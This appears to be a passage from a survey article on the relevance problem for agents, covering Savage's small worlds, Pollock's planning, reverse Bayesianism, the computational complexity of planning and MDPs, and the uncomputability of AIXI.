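### Effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson treat relevance as a balance between the effect that processing a piece of information has on the agent's beliefs and the mental effort it takes. Information is more relevant if it has more effect for the same effort, or the same effect for less.

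Suppose you have a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. The message that you have won $500 is more relevant than the message that you have won one of the three prizes, because you learn more from it and it is no harder to process. Now suppose someone tells you that exactly one of two statements is true: that you have not won $500, or that the square root of 2207 is not 49. The square root is not 49, so you must have won $500. This message has the same effect as the first message, but it is less relevant because it takes more work to understand.

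An agent can't compare every combination of new information and old memories to find the most relevant, because the comparison would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson propose that the agent starts with what is easiest to notice and what comes to mind most easily. This is a reasonable guide, because evolution and learning have made important things easy to notice. For example, people attend more to looming objects than to receding ones, and more to their own children than to other people's.

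The agent then puts more effort into a line of thought while its effects are growing. If the effects are shrinking after a grace period, the agent drops that line of thought. The agent has several lines of thought to choose from at any time, so in principle it can solve Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking by leaving one when another looks more promising.

This is close to a procedure, since a programmer could implement the starting and stopping rules and count the steps as effort. Effect is harder to measure because Sperber and Wilson give no unit for it and suppose that the mind responds to changes in effect without calculating amounts. A natural unit for a utility maximiser would be the expected improvement in its decision.

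They also rely on memory being well organised, and say they have no theory of memory of their own. But their analyses predict which pieces of information people will recall together, and psychologists can test this by seeing whether one piece speeds up the processing of another. They concede that they have not solved Fodor's version of the problem, which they doubt is well posed. Their procedure would abandon some promising lines of thought too early, which they accept as realistic.

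### Competition for a global workspace

In 2005 Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain copes by having many processes look for relevant information at once. They built on Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Each process deals only with its own speciality, so none has to survey everything the agent knows. Those that find something compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's message to all the processes, which respond and compete again.

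A robot built this way would send its plan to pull the wagon to every process. A process that tracks which objects rest on others would signal that the bomb will move too. The process that deals with wall colours would return nothing, but the robot would lose no time waiting for it.

Suppose such a design has a million processes, each with its own processor. A round takes as long as the slowest process, plus the time to find the strongest message. If the messages compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finding the strongest takes about twenty steps. The machine still does a million checks, but it does them at the same time. Shanahan and Baars thus explain how parallel computers would help, which nobody could do when Dennett dismissed hopes for them as handwaving.

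The design still needs the right specialists, and the strength of each message has to match its importance. It may also struggle with facts that matter only in combination. The process that tracks the day of the week has no basis for sending a strong message about the blue cup. If its message never wins a round, the process that tracks the grandson's visits may never receive the information that today is Thursday.

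### Skills without representations

Dreyfus and Wheeler blame the problem on the assumption that an agent must represent its context in order to respond to it. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment for their activities. Each piece of equipment is connected to many others. Wheeler's computer is connected to his office, the paper he is writing and his academic career, but also to computer games and negotiations with his son about how long to play them. Representing all these connections might be endless. In Dreyfus's view, a skilled person doesn't need to represent them, because having a skill means being ready for what normally turns up.

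Wheeler finds this incomplete without an explanation of how a machine could have such skills. He suggests that fluent action within a single context comes from special-purpose couplings between an agent and its surroundings. For example, a female cricket's ears indicate direction well only at about the pitch of a male's song, so she can find a mate without first deciding which sounds are relevant. In the 1990s, the robotics researcher Barbara Webb built robots that track songs in much the same way.

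This is a real mechanism, and it uses measurably few resources. But it works because evolution or an engineer has already fixed which sound matters. Dreyfus complained that early robots of this general type "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

The harder task is to move between contexts when nobody can list them in advance. To explain this, Wheeler appeals to continuous reciprocal causation, in which the parts of a system constantly influence one another, making it hard to assign each part a separate function. Brains may well be like this, but so are many systems that are very bad at judging relevance. Continuous reciprocal causation is a property that a successful mechanism might have, and nobody can measure how much computation the mechanism would need until someone specifies it.

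### Relevance realization

In 2012 the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and two colleagues argued that a scientific theory of what is relevant is impossible, because relevant things have nothing in common except that they matter to some agent at some time. They thought a theory could still explain how agents come to treat things as relevant, a process they called relevance realization. They described agents as continually balancing opposed pressures, such as exploiting what already works and exploring alternatives.

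Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others claimed in 2024 that working out what is relevant is not a computational process. They argued that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but living things mostly face situations that nobody has defined for them. An organism must first turn such a situation into a definite problem. It can do this because it has to keep itself alive, which makes some things matter to it.

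Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, considers a person who knows not to turn up to a colleague's dinner empty-handed. The person can apply this whether the invitation comes by voice, email or post, and can comply by bringing wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. Miracchi argues that the person is responding to what the invitation means, whereas a computational process responds only to the form of its symbols.

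She compares intelligence to the regulation of body temperature, which depends on many mechanisms but is not the same as any one of them. Yet she is optimistic about building artificial agents that use relevant information intelligently, and she expects computation to be part of the explanation. Her example about invitations has become less persuasive, since language models now recognise them in almost any wording.

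The main objection to the stronger claim is that a process can be computable without starting from a well-defined problem. Natural selection doesn't start from one, but biologists write programs that simulate it. If an organism's cells follow laws that a program can calculate, a program could in principle simulate the organism as it works out what matters. Ruling this out would require a proof that no program could do it, comparable to Turing's proof about programs that never stop, and nobody has produced a generally accepted one.

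A robot could pick out the right facts in time to save its battery without caring about the battery. Defenders could reply that nothing would really matter to a simulated organism, which may be true, but the organism might still be able to tell which facts are relevant.

It is also hard to estimate how much work relevance realization would take. Some of the opposed pressures, such as exploring versus exploiting, are definite enough to program, and a programmer can count the steps involved in balancing them. But if the rest of the process is not computational, it has no steps to count, and the theory gives no way to predict whether an agent that relied on it would get the battery out before the bomb went off.

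## Where do the agent's lists of states and actions come from?

The relevance problem arises before anyone can calculate expected utility, because somebody has to choose which acts, states and outcomes to list, as in the umbrella example. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, 2nd ed.; first published 1954) defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", but he gave no rule for telling which aspects are relevant.

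### Savage's omelette

Savage's best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage listed the outcomes without numbers. Suppose the egg has a 20% chance of being rotten and the outcomes have the utilities in brackets:

| Act | Egg is good (0.8) | Egg is rotten (0.2) | Expected utility |
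|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) | 8.6 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) | 7.2 |

The cook should use the saucer. But the cook may not be sure that one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage dealt with this by adding the question to the description of the states, which makes four states instead of two. Suppose a rotten egg has a 50% chance of spoiling the omelette, and otherwise only makes it taste a little odd, which has a utility of 8. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.8. The saucer still has 8.6, so the cook should now use the bowl.

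The smaller table would have given the right answer if the cook had entered 4, the average of 0 and 8, for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl. But a cook who had never thought about the question would have had no reason to enter 4.

Savage dealt with missing acts in the same way. If the omelette is ruined, the cook has to find something else for breakfast, so "break into bowl" should become several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He thought using a larger world than necessary does no harm in principle. Ignoring some distinctions between states turns a larger world into a smaller one. For example, if the cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, the single state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen.

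### Looking before leaping

If the agent fixes every omission by enlarging its table, the table eventually covers the whole history of the universe, and the agent makes a single decision about how to spend the rest of its life. Savage associated this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap". He wrote that the ideal, carried to its logical extreme, is "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond human ability, and people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

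The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage took this to mean confining your attention to a world so small that, within it, you can look before you leap. He intended expected-utility theory for these small worlds. He could not give criteria for selecting them, and believed that the selection might depend on judgement and experience that nobody can turn into complete general rules. But he noted that everyone has a lot of practice at selecting small worlds, and that people largely agree on their selections.

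*Making decisions in large worlds* uses the same proverbs to argue that rational choice needs more than Bayesian decision theory, in which agents maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. It calls a world large if it contains some bridges that the agent cannot cross before coming to them.

### When is a small world good enough?

Savage tried to define when a small world agrees with the larger one, which he called the grand world. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. But the convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a bad purchase if a family illness is about to leave him short of money. So each outcome in the small world is a gamble in the grand world, and its utility should be an average over everything the small world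 leaves out.

Savage proved that if the agent's preferences within the small world satisfy his axioms, these averages always work as a utility function. He found this somewhat surprising. The probabilities are less reliable. For them to agree with those of the grand world, the small world must also satisfy

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for any two of its outcomes f and g, measured by their grand-world utilities, and any of its events B with a probability above zero. In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better the agent expects one outcome to be than another.

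Suppose Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. The sedan has a utility of 50 in either, while the convertible has 80 in a sunny summer and 60 in a wet one. Ticket A wins the convertible if the summer is sunny and the sedan if it is wet. Ticket B wins the sedan if it is sunny and the convertible if it is wet. A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65, and B has 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55. If Jones used the convertible's average utility of 70 instead, he would wrongly calculate 60 for both tickets. The condition fails because the convertible is better than the sedan by 30 in a sunny summer and only 10 in a wet one. Someone who tried to infer Jones's probabilities from his preferences between such tickets would conclude that he thought a sunny summer three times as likely as a wet one.

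In an ordinary lottery the condition holds, because the winning number doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys a car. Savage was confident about cases like this but could not find a practical test for others. He admitted that checking the condition seems to require taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but still saw reason for caution.

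Savage's condition precisely defines when an omission is harmless. But an agent would generally have to examine the grand world to check this condition, and the point of using a small world was to avoid doing that. Dennett's robot R2D1 had the same difficulty when it inspected every implication in order to ignore most of them.

### Plans without end

The list of acts raises a separate problem. Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* that agents have to choose between plans rather than single actions, and that there is usually no best plan.

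His argument for choosing plans concerns an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once risks damaging the springs, but it may still be the best single trip, since any other trip leaves half the cargo behind. Making two trips is better if there is time, but a list of single trips does not include that option.

Once the agent compares plans, however, it can keep adding to them. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 has an expected utility of 10, and delivering it to office 2 has 8. Recharging its battery adds another 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging has an expected utility of 13, which is better than delivering to office 1 alone. But delivering to office 1 and then recharging has 15, and the robot can always improve on a plan by adding another useful errand. It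 can therefore never accept a plan if it has to find one that no other plan beats.

Pollock objected that excluding plans that combine unrelated goals would also exclude the plan to make two trips with the truck, since delivering the gold and delivering the silver are separate goals.

Decision theorists have a better reply: compare complete policies. A policy that covers every situation for the rest of the robot's existence already settles whether and when it recharges, so nobody can improve the policy by adding an errand. Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. If there are finitely many policies, at least one has the highest expected utility.

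Pollock answered that no realistic agent could find such a policy. An agent that recognises only 300 yes/no properties can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. For comparison, he cited an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He accepted that general rules might cover many situations at once, but called it "preposterous" to suppose that they would make the task feasible in the real world.

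With this answer, Pollock's claim changes from there being no best plan to an agent being unable to find the best complete policy. One of his own examples shows that the number of situations does not establish this. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between chances it can pay $1 to look at the table. Pollock calculated that the agent could reach more than 301³⁰⁰ states of knowledge, or about 10⁷⁴⁴.

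Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push on a block gains 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average. If the block is still there afterwards, it must be greasy, so a second push gains only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. None of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem. He concluded that agents should ignore situations their plan will never lead to. But the example shows that a very large problem can have a very short solution, so Pollock would need a further argument that real problems lack short solutions.

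### Improving plans along the way

Pollock proposed that agents should keep improving their plans instead of searching for the best one. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan M. It should make a change C to the master plan if and only if

EV(MΔC) − EV(M) > 0

where EV is expected value and MΔC is the master plan after the change. A change can remove plans as well as add them. If a robot truck that plans to buy fuel finds a cheaper station, for example, it should add the new stop and delete the old one.

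A master plan is far smaller than a complete policy. A master plan made up of thirty ten-step plans contains 300 instructions, whereas a policy for every combination of 300 conditions needs 2³⁰⁰. The agent also doesn't have to replan everything each time it takes on a small new goal. It assumes that a new plan will add its own expected value to the total unless it has reason to think that the plans interfere with each other.

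That assumption saves a lot of work, but the agent still has to notice the exceptions. A plan that uses a lot of battery power may ruin a seemingly unrelated plan. Pollock thought programmers could write algorithms to search for such conflicts, but conceded that it "remains to be seen" whether these could be efficient. His rule also applies only to changes the agent has already thought of. He suggested finding candidates by starting with a valuable goal and working backwards to the conditions for achieving it, but called this part of his proposal highly speculative.

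### Discovering new possibilities

An agent that revises its plans as it goes may also discover possibilities that were on none of its lists. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, cannot add them. When an agent learns that A is true, the rule sets its new probability for B to P(A and B)/P(A). This removes possibilities in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but any possibility that had a probability of zero stays at zero.

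Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extended expected-utility theory to these cases. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

In their theory, a state specifies what consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two possible consequences therefore give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. For the household robot, with its ten actions, going from two consequences to three would increase the number of conceivable states from 1,024 to 59,049. Discovering a new act splits each old state into several, one for each consequence the new act could have.

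Under reverse Bayesianism, new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state the rule as

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B)

where P and P⁺ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and A and B are simple, incompatible propositions that it already considered possible. In their example, you are wondering which foreign film your local cinema is showing, and think it twice as likely to be German as French. You then realise that it might be a drama, when you had considered only thrillers and comedies. According to the rule, you should still think German twice as likely as French.

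Now suppose you realise that the film might be Italian, and give this a probability of 10%. German then falls from 66.7% to 60% and French from 33.3% to 30%. The rule preserves the ratio between German and French but doesn't determine the probability that the film is Italian.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under the assumptions its defenders make. In Karni and Vierø's model, for instance, the states that come with a new consequence are incompatible with all the old ones. But they deny that rational agents must always follow the rule. They argue that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it replaces its old set of possibilities with an entirely new one, which can change how it understands the relations between propositions it already knew of. There is then no clear line between the beliefs the discovery affects and those that should stay the same.

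Suppose you think a German film is more likely only because there is a German poster outside the cinema. Then it occurs to you for the first time that the staff may have left up last week's poster. It seems reasonable to move the two probabilities closer together, but the rule forbids this. A defender of the rule could say that you are reassessing old evidence as well as becoming aware of something new. That may be right, but reassessment and new awareness happen together so often that a rule for new awareness alone would have limited use.

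Others have tried to repair the theory. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that we need a theory of how an agent's awareness changes before we can formulate a rule for how it then assigns probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slight doubts about its original probabilities may not appear to follow reverse Bayesianism, because becoming aware of something can lead it to abandon those probabilities for another set it had been considering.

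All these theories concern what an agent should believe once it has thought of a new possibility. They do not explain why it thought of that possibility rather than another, or how it could have done so sooner. An agent can reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of", which may make it more cautious, but it still won't know where to look. If Fodor was right that any belief may bear on any other, the missing possibility could come from any subject.

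Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the water and the fever. They could have used reverse Bayesianism to adjust their probabilities after somebody suggested a connection, but it would not have led them to suspect the bowls.

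## How hard is it to find the best action?

Suppose the household robot has complete lists of 40 facts, ten actions, the probabilities of their effects and a utility for every outcome. It still has to find the best course of action. Forty yes/no facts give 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. If the robot plans 20 steps ahead, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, and a computer that evaluated a billion per second would need about 3,170 years. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

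The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. He was developing control methods that store a value for every state, so the storage needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each joint's range is divided into 100 angles, a robot arm with one joint has 100 positions to store, and an arm with six joints has 10¹².

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the public body that funded it. His report blamed combinatorial explosion for much of the field's disappointing progress. Lighthill thought that general methods that worked on toy problems would fail on realistic ones, which have far more possibilities. He also thought that the successful programs relied on what their programmers knew about a particular problem. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

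### A large count does not make a problem hard

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can have a simple solution, as with Pollock's 300 blocks. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to order 40 names, but a computer can sort them alphabetically in well under a millisecond, without looking at most of the orderings.

Planning has a shortcut too, and Bellman found it. Take a smaller robot with ten facts and ten actions, whose sensors report every fact, so that its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has 1,024 states. A policy gives one of ten actions for each state, so there are 10¹⁰²⁴ policies. But a method called value iteration finds the best one without listing them. It relies on the Bellman equation:

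V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the highest expected utility the robot can get from state s onwards. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for putting a cup away once it reaches the cupboard, and γ is 0.9. From the kitchen it can go through the dining room, which takes an extra step, or straight through the hall, where it has a 20% chance of tripping over the cat and breaking the cup. The program starts by setting every V to 0 and then applies the equation to all the states again and again:

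| | Cupboard | Dining room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second sweep | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 (hall) |
| Third sweep | 10 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 (dining room) |

After two sweeps the hall looks like the best route from the kitchen, but a third sweep shows that the dining room is better.

This works because the best thing to do at the cupboard is the same however the robot got there. The program works it out once, and every plan that passes through the cupboard can use the answer. So it makes 1,024 choices between ten actions instead of one choice between 10¹⁰²⁴ policies. Each sweep covers every state, action and possible next state, which takes about ten million multiplications (1,024 × 10 × 1,024). Twenty sweeps are enough to plan 20 steps ahead. If the robot has no fixed stopping point and γ is 0.95, 135 sweeps reduce the error to a thousandth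 of its original size, and a computer can do them in a second or two.

If each action has only two possible results, such as the cup arriving safely or catching on the tablecloth, a sweep for the robot with 40 facts takes 2.2 × 10¹³ multiplications, or about six hours at a billion per second. With about nine terabytes of memory, the robot could plan 20 steps ahead in five days instead of 3,170 years. But with 60 facts, a single sweep would take 730 years.

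Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) confirmed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that programs can solve MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states. They also proved that the problem is P-complete, which means that spreading the work over many processors most likely can't speed it up much. But a designer can describe a robot's world with 40 true-or-false facts, which is far shorter than listing the trillion or so states those facts allow. The question is whether a program can take advantage of the shorter description.

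### Finding any plan at all

The simplest starting point is a robot that only has to reach a goal, such as having the cup on the table and the cupboard closed, and whose actions' effects are certain. The STRIPS program tried to solve this problem. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

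One reason the best action can be hard to find is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose a robot has to turn on a row of 40 switches that are all off. It can turn on a switch only when all the switches before that one are on, and doing so turns those earlier switches off. The switches behave like a binary counter, so turning them all on takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 actions, or about 35,000 years at one action per second.

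A program can check whether such a plan exists without storing it. It tries each state as a possible halfway point and checks whether the robot can get there in half the steps and reach the goal in the other half. It then splits each half in the same way until, after 40 rounds, each check covers a single action. The program needs to store only about 40 states at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE, although the program may run for an enormously long time. To prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander showed how to translate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory into a planning problem whose actions imitate the computer's steps.

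He then looked for restrictions that would make planning tractable and found that they have to be severe. Planning is still PSPACE-complete when each action has only two preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can act) and two effects. Moving the blue cup is one such action. The cup must be in the cupboard and the cupboard must be open, and afterwards the cup is on the table and no longer in the cupboard.

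If actions can make facts true but never make them false, no plan needs more actions than there are facts, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Bylander found three cases in which it is tractable:

- Actions have no preconditions.
- Each action has one precondition, and the number of goals is limited.
- Each action changes one fact, and its preconditions never require a fact to be false.

Finding the shortest plan can be harder than finding any plan. If actions have no preconditions and only make facts true, the robot can reach every achievable goal by performing all its actions. But if each action can achieve three goals at once, finding the smallest set of actions that achieves all the goals is NP-complete.

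Researchers still don't know exactly which restrictions on actions make planning easier than PSPACE-complete. Bylander conjectured that giving each action one effect and a fixed number of preconditions would be enough. Jonsson and colleagues disproved this in 2014 by showing that planning is still PSPACE-complete with two preconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one effect. This problem is at least as hard as any in NP, but nobody has proved whether it belongs to NP. It would belong to NP if every solvable case had a plan of polynomial length. Using a program that solves logical formulas, the paper proves that solvable cases with five facts never need more than 29 actions, and those with six never need more than 39. The calculation for six facts took about two weeks on one processor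 core, and the researchers could not establish a maximum for seven.

### When effects are uncertain

A factored MDP is an MDP described by facts instead of a list of states. The dynamic Bayesian networks that Boutilier and Goldszmidt used are one way to write it down. In 1997 Michael Littman proved that deciding whether a factored MDP has a good enough policy is EXPTIME-complete if there is no short limit on the number of steps.

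The extra difficulty comes from chance. A robot that must succeed with certainty needs a response to everything that might happen, just as a winning strategy in chess needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. Planning under uncertainty therefore includes games such as chess on boards of any size, where finding a winning strategy takes exponential time.

Littman's result, unlike Bylander's, does not depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) also point out in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that when a system's description is very compact, there is provably no polynomial-time method for computing the best policy.

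A compact description does not guarantee a fast solution. Value iteration takes time exponential in the number of facts, and so does every other method on the hardest factored MDPs. No method can therefore be fast in every case, but a program can still exploit the structure of a particular problem.

### Working out the probabilities

So far the planner could look up the probability of each result, but an agent often has to infer probabilities from a network of connected facts. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

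He encoded a logic problem in the network. Suppose 40 variables are each independently true or false with equal probability, and a further variable is true exactly when the 40 values satisfy some logical formula. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is called SAT, and it is the best-known NP-complete problem.

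Perhaps an agent only needs approximate probabilities. It could simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the last variable is true, which would usually give that variable's probability to within one percentage point. Sampling won't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion, but the difference rarely affects a decision.

The difficulty returns when the agent takes evidence into account. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability given some evidence is also NP-hard, even if the answer may be wrong by almost 0.5. Suppose the evidence is that the formula is true. If the estimated probability that the first variable is true is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes that variable true. If the estimate is lower, some solution makes it false. The program can fix the first variable accordingly and repeat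 the process for the others, reaching a complete solution after 40 estimates. Simulation fails here because it may produce almost no cases that match the evidence.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that similar problems arise even with only two states, two actions and two signals. Liu's agent has a fixed, finite list of states, actions and utilities. It receives a signal and knows the process that produced it, but isn't given the signal's probability in each state. Choosing the best action is then intractable in general, unless one action is best in every state. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class that includes the problem of deciding whether most assignments of truth values satisfy a logical formula. This is a weaker assumption than that P differs from NP.

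We can apply Liu's results to the walker with the umbrella if we give getting wet a utility of 1, because Liu requires utilities above zero. With the umbrella she gets 5 in any weather. The most she could get is 5 in rain and 10 when it is dry, so always taking the umbrella guarantees her at least half the highest expected utility available. Liu proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee more than half after every signal from every possible forecasting process. To guarantee even 51%, she would have to interpret forecasts whose meaning depends on the solution of a hard puzzle.

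The guarantee is demanding because it rules out failure on even one signal. Doing well on average is also intractable in general, under other standard assumptions, but it becomes tractable if the number of possible signals grows only polynomially. A forecast that says "rain", "showers" or "dry" is well within this limit. The walker can simulate the forecasting process many times and count how often each forecast goes with rain. She will misjudge some rare forecasts, but this barely lowers her average utility.

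### Acting without seeing everything

If the robot cannot see whether the cat is in the hall, its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and its policy has to specify an action for every history of signals. With two possible signals at each step, a 20-step policy has to cover over a million histories.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the designer lists the states one by one. If the agent receives no signals at all, the problem is only NP-complete, because a policy is then a list of actions and a program can quickly check how good the list is.

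They also asked whether an agent could do all the hard work in advance. The machine that plays tic-tac-toe from a table does this, and many people would say that evolution or training does it for animals and robots. They found that it most likely does not help in general, because for some POMDPs an agent with polynomial memory and time for each decision could not follow the best policy even after unlimited preparation. Settling for simpler policies does not make the problem tractable either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy in a class between NP and PSPACE.

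When there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes uncomputable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no program can always decide whether there is a plan whose probability of success is above a given threshold.

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and reads a string of letters, each of which moves it to a new state at random, with known probabilities. It accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states. Earlier work had shown that no program can always decide whether a machine accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. This becomes a planning problem if each letter is an action, the accepting states are the goal, and the agent sees nothing until it has finished. A plan is then a string, and its probability of success is the probability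 that the machine accepts it. A program that could always decide whether some plan's probability of success is above the threshold could therefore decide the same question about these machines, so no such program exists.

The result about the machines comes in turn from Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. A string can record a program's entire run, up to the point where the program stops. The machine can't store a whole step of a long record, but it can use random checks to test whether each step follows from the one before, and repeating the record many times makes these checks reliable. The machine can be built to accept some string with high probability if and only if the program eventually stops.

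This difficulty arises because plans can be arbitrarily long, and it has little to do with the number of states. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension*, proved that several such questions stay undecidable even when the numbers of states and letters are fixed.

Madani and colleagues proved corresponding results for approximation, and for POMDPs in which later rewards count for less. But these results matter little in practice for an agent that discounts the future. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, everything after the first 135 steps can contribute at most a thousandth of the maximum possible utility. A program can ignore the later steps and compute a nearly optimal policy, although this might take far too long. It can't always decide whether the exact optimum is above a given threshold, because the two might be equal.

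### AIXI

In all these problems the designer has told the agent how its world works. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best agent would do if it started with almost no knowledge and had unlimited computing power. His answer was AIXI, an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, so unlike Savage's cook, it never has to choose a small world.

At each step AIXI performs an action and receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the value of a policy p as

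V(p) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q)

The sum runs over all programs q that would have produced the agent's observations so far, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and V(p, q) is the total future reward that p would collect if q were the real environment. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. This is the expected-utility rule, except that the probabilities come from program lengths. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

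Suppose only two programs fit the agent's observations. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. The second is 12 bits long and gives nothing for going left and 6 for going right. The first has four times the weight of the second, so going left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and going right scores 1 × 6 = 6, and AIXI goes right. If it then receives no reward, it drops the second program from the sum.

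Hutter's agent maximises rewards from its environment, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition to utility functions over whole histories.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a short proof that no program can implement AIXI. If one could, somebody could write a second program, an environment that runs a copy of AIXI and compares the agent's actions with the copy's. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. Since this environment is a program, it has a fixed positive weight w in AIXI's sum. If AIXI acts in this environment, it gradually learns that its own policy earns nothing, and the value it expects falls towards zero. But deviating always has a value of at least w, because this environment still fits everything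 AIXI has seen. Eventually the value of AIXI's policy falls below w, so deviating would be better, which contradicts AIXI's definition as the agent that chooses the best policy.

Leike and Hutter also asked whether a program could at least approach AIXI's choices. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They argued that any useful model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, and showed that AIXI as originally defined is not.

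One obstacle is that two actions may have the same value. A program can keep calculating more decimal places but may never determine whether the values are equal. The other obstacle is that AIXI's original definition, for an agent with no fixed lifetime, counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, and another gives 0.01 and lets the world continue, this version of AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count all rewards and let the agent choose any action whose value is close enough to the best, which makes the agent limit computable.

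AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn about its environment. Leike and Hutter prove that if the environment is known, computable and certain to continue, and the discounting is computable, some program can compute a policy as close to optimal as we like. But AIXI has to weigh every program that might be its environment, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce another observation.

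### AIXItl

Hutter's own response was AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and use at most t steps of computation per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will lead to. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate the reward. Then, for each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

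Hutter proved that, by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee doesn't cover a good program that cannot support its actions with high estimates, or one whose proof is too long.

The running time for each decision is of order t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about enough for a dozen letters of text, there are 10³⁰ programs to run. Even at a billion programs per second, one decision would take about 40 trillion years. The proof search that comes first takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor of 2^l "unreasonably large".

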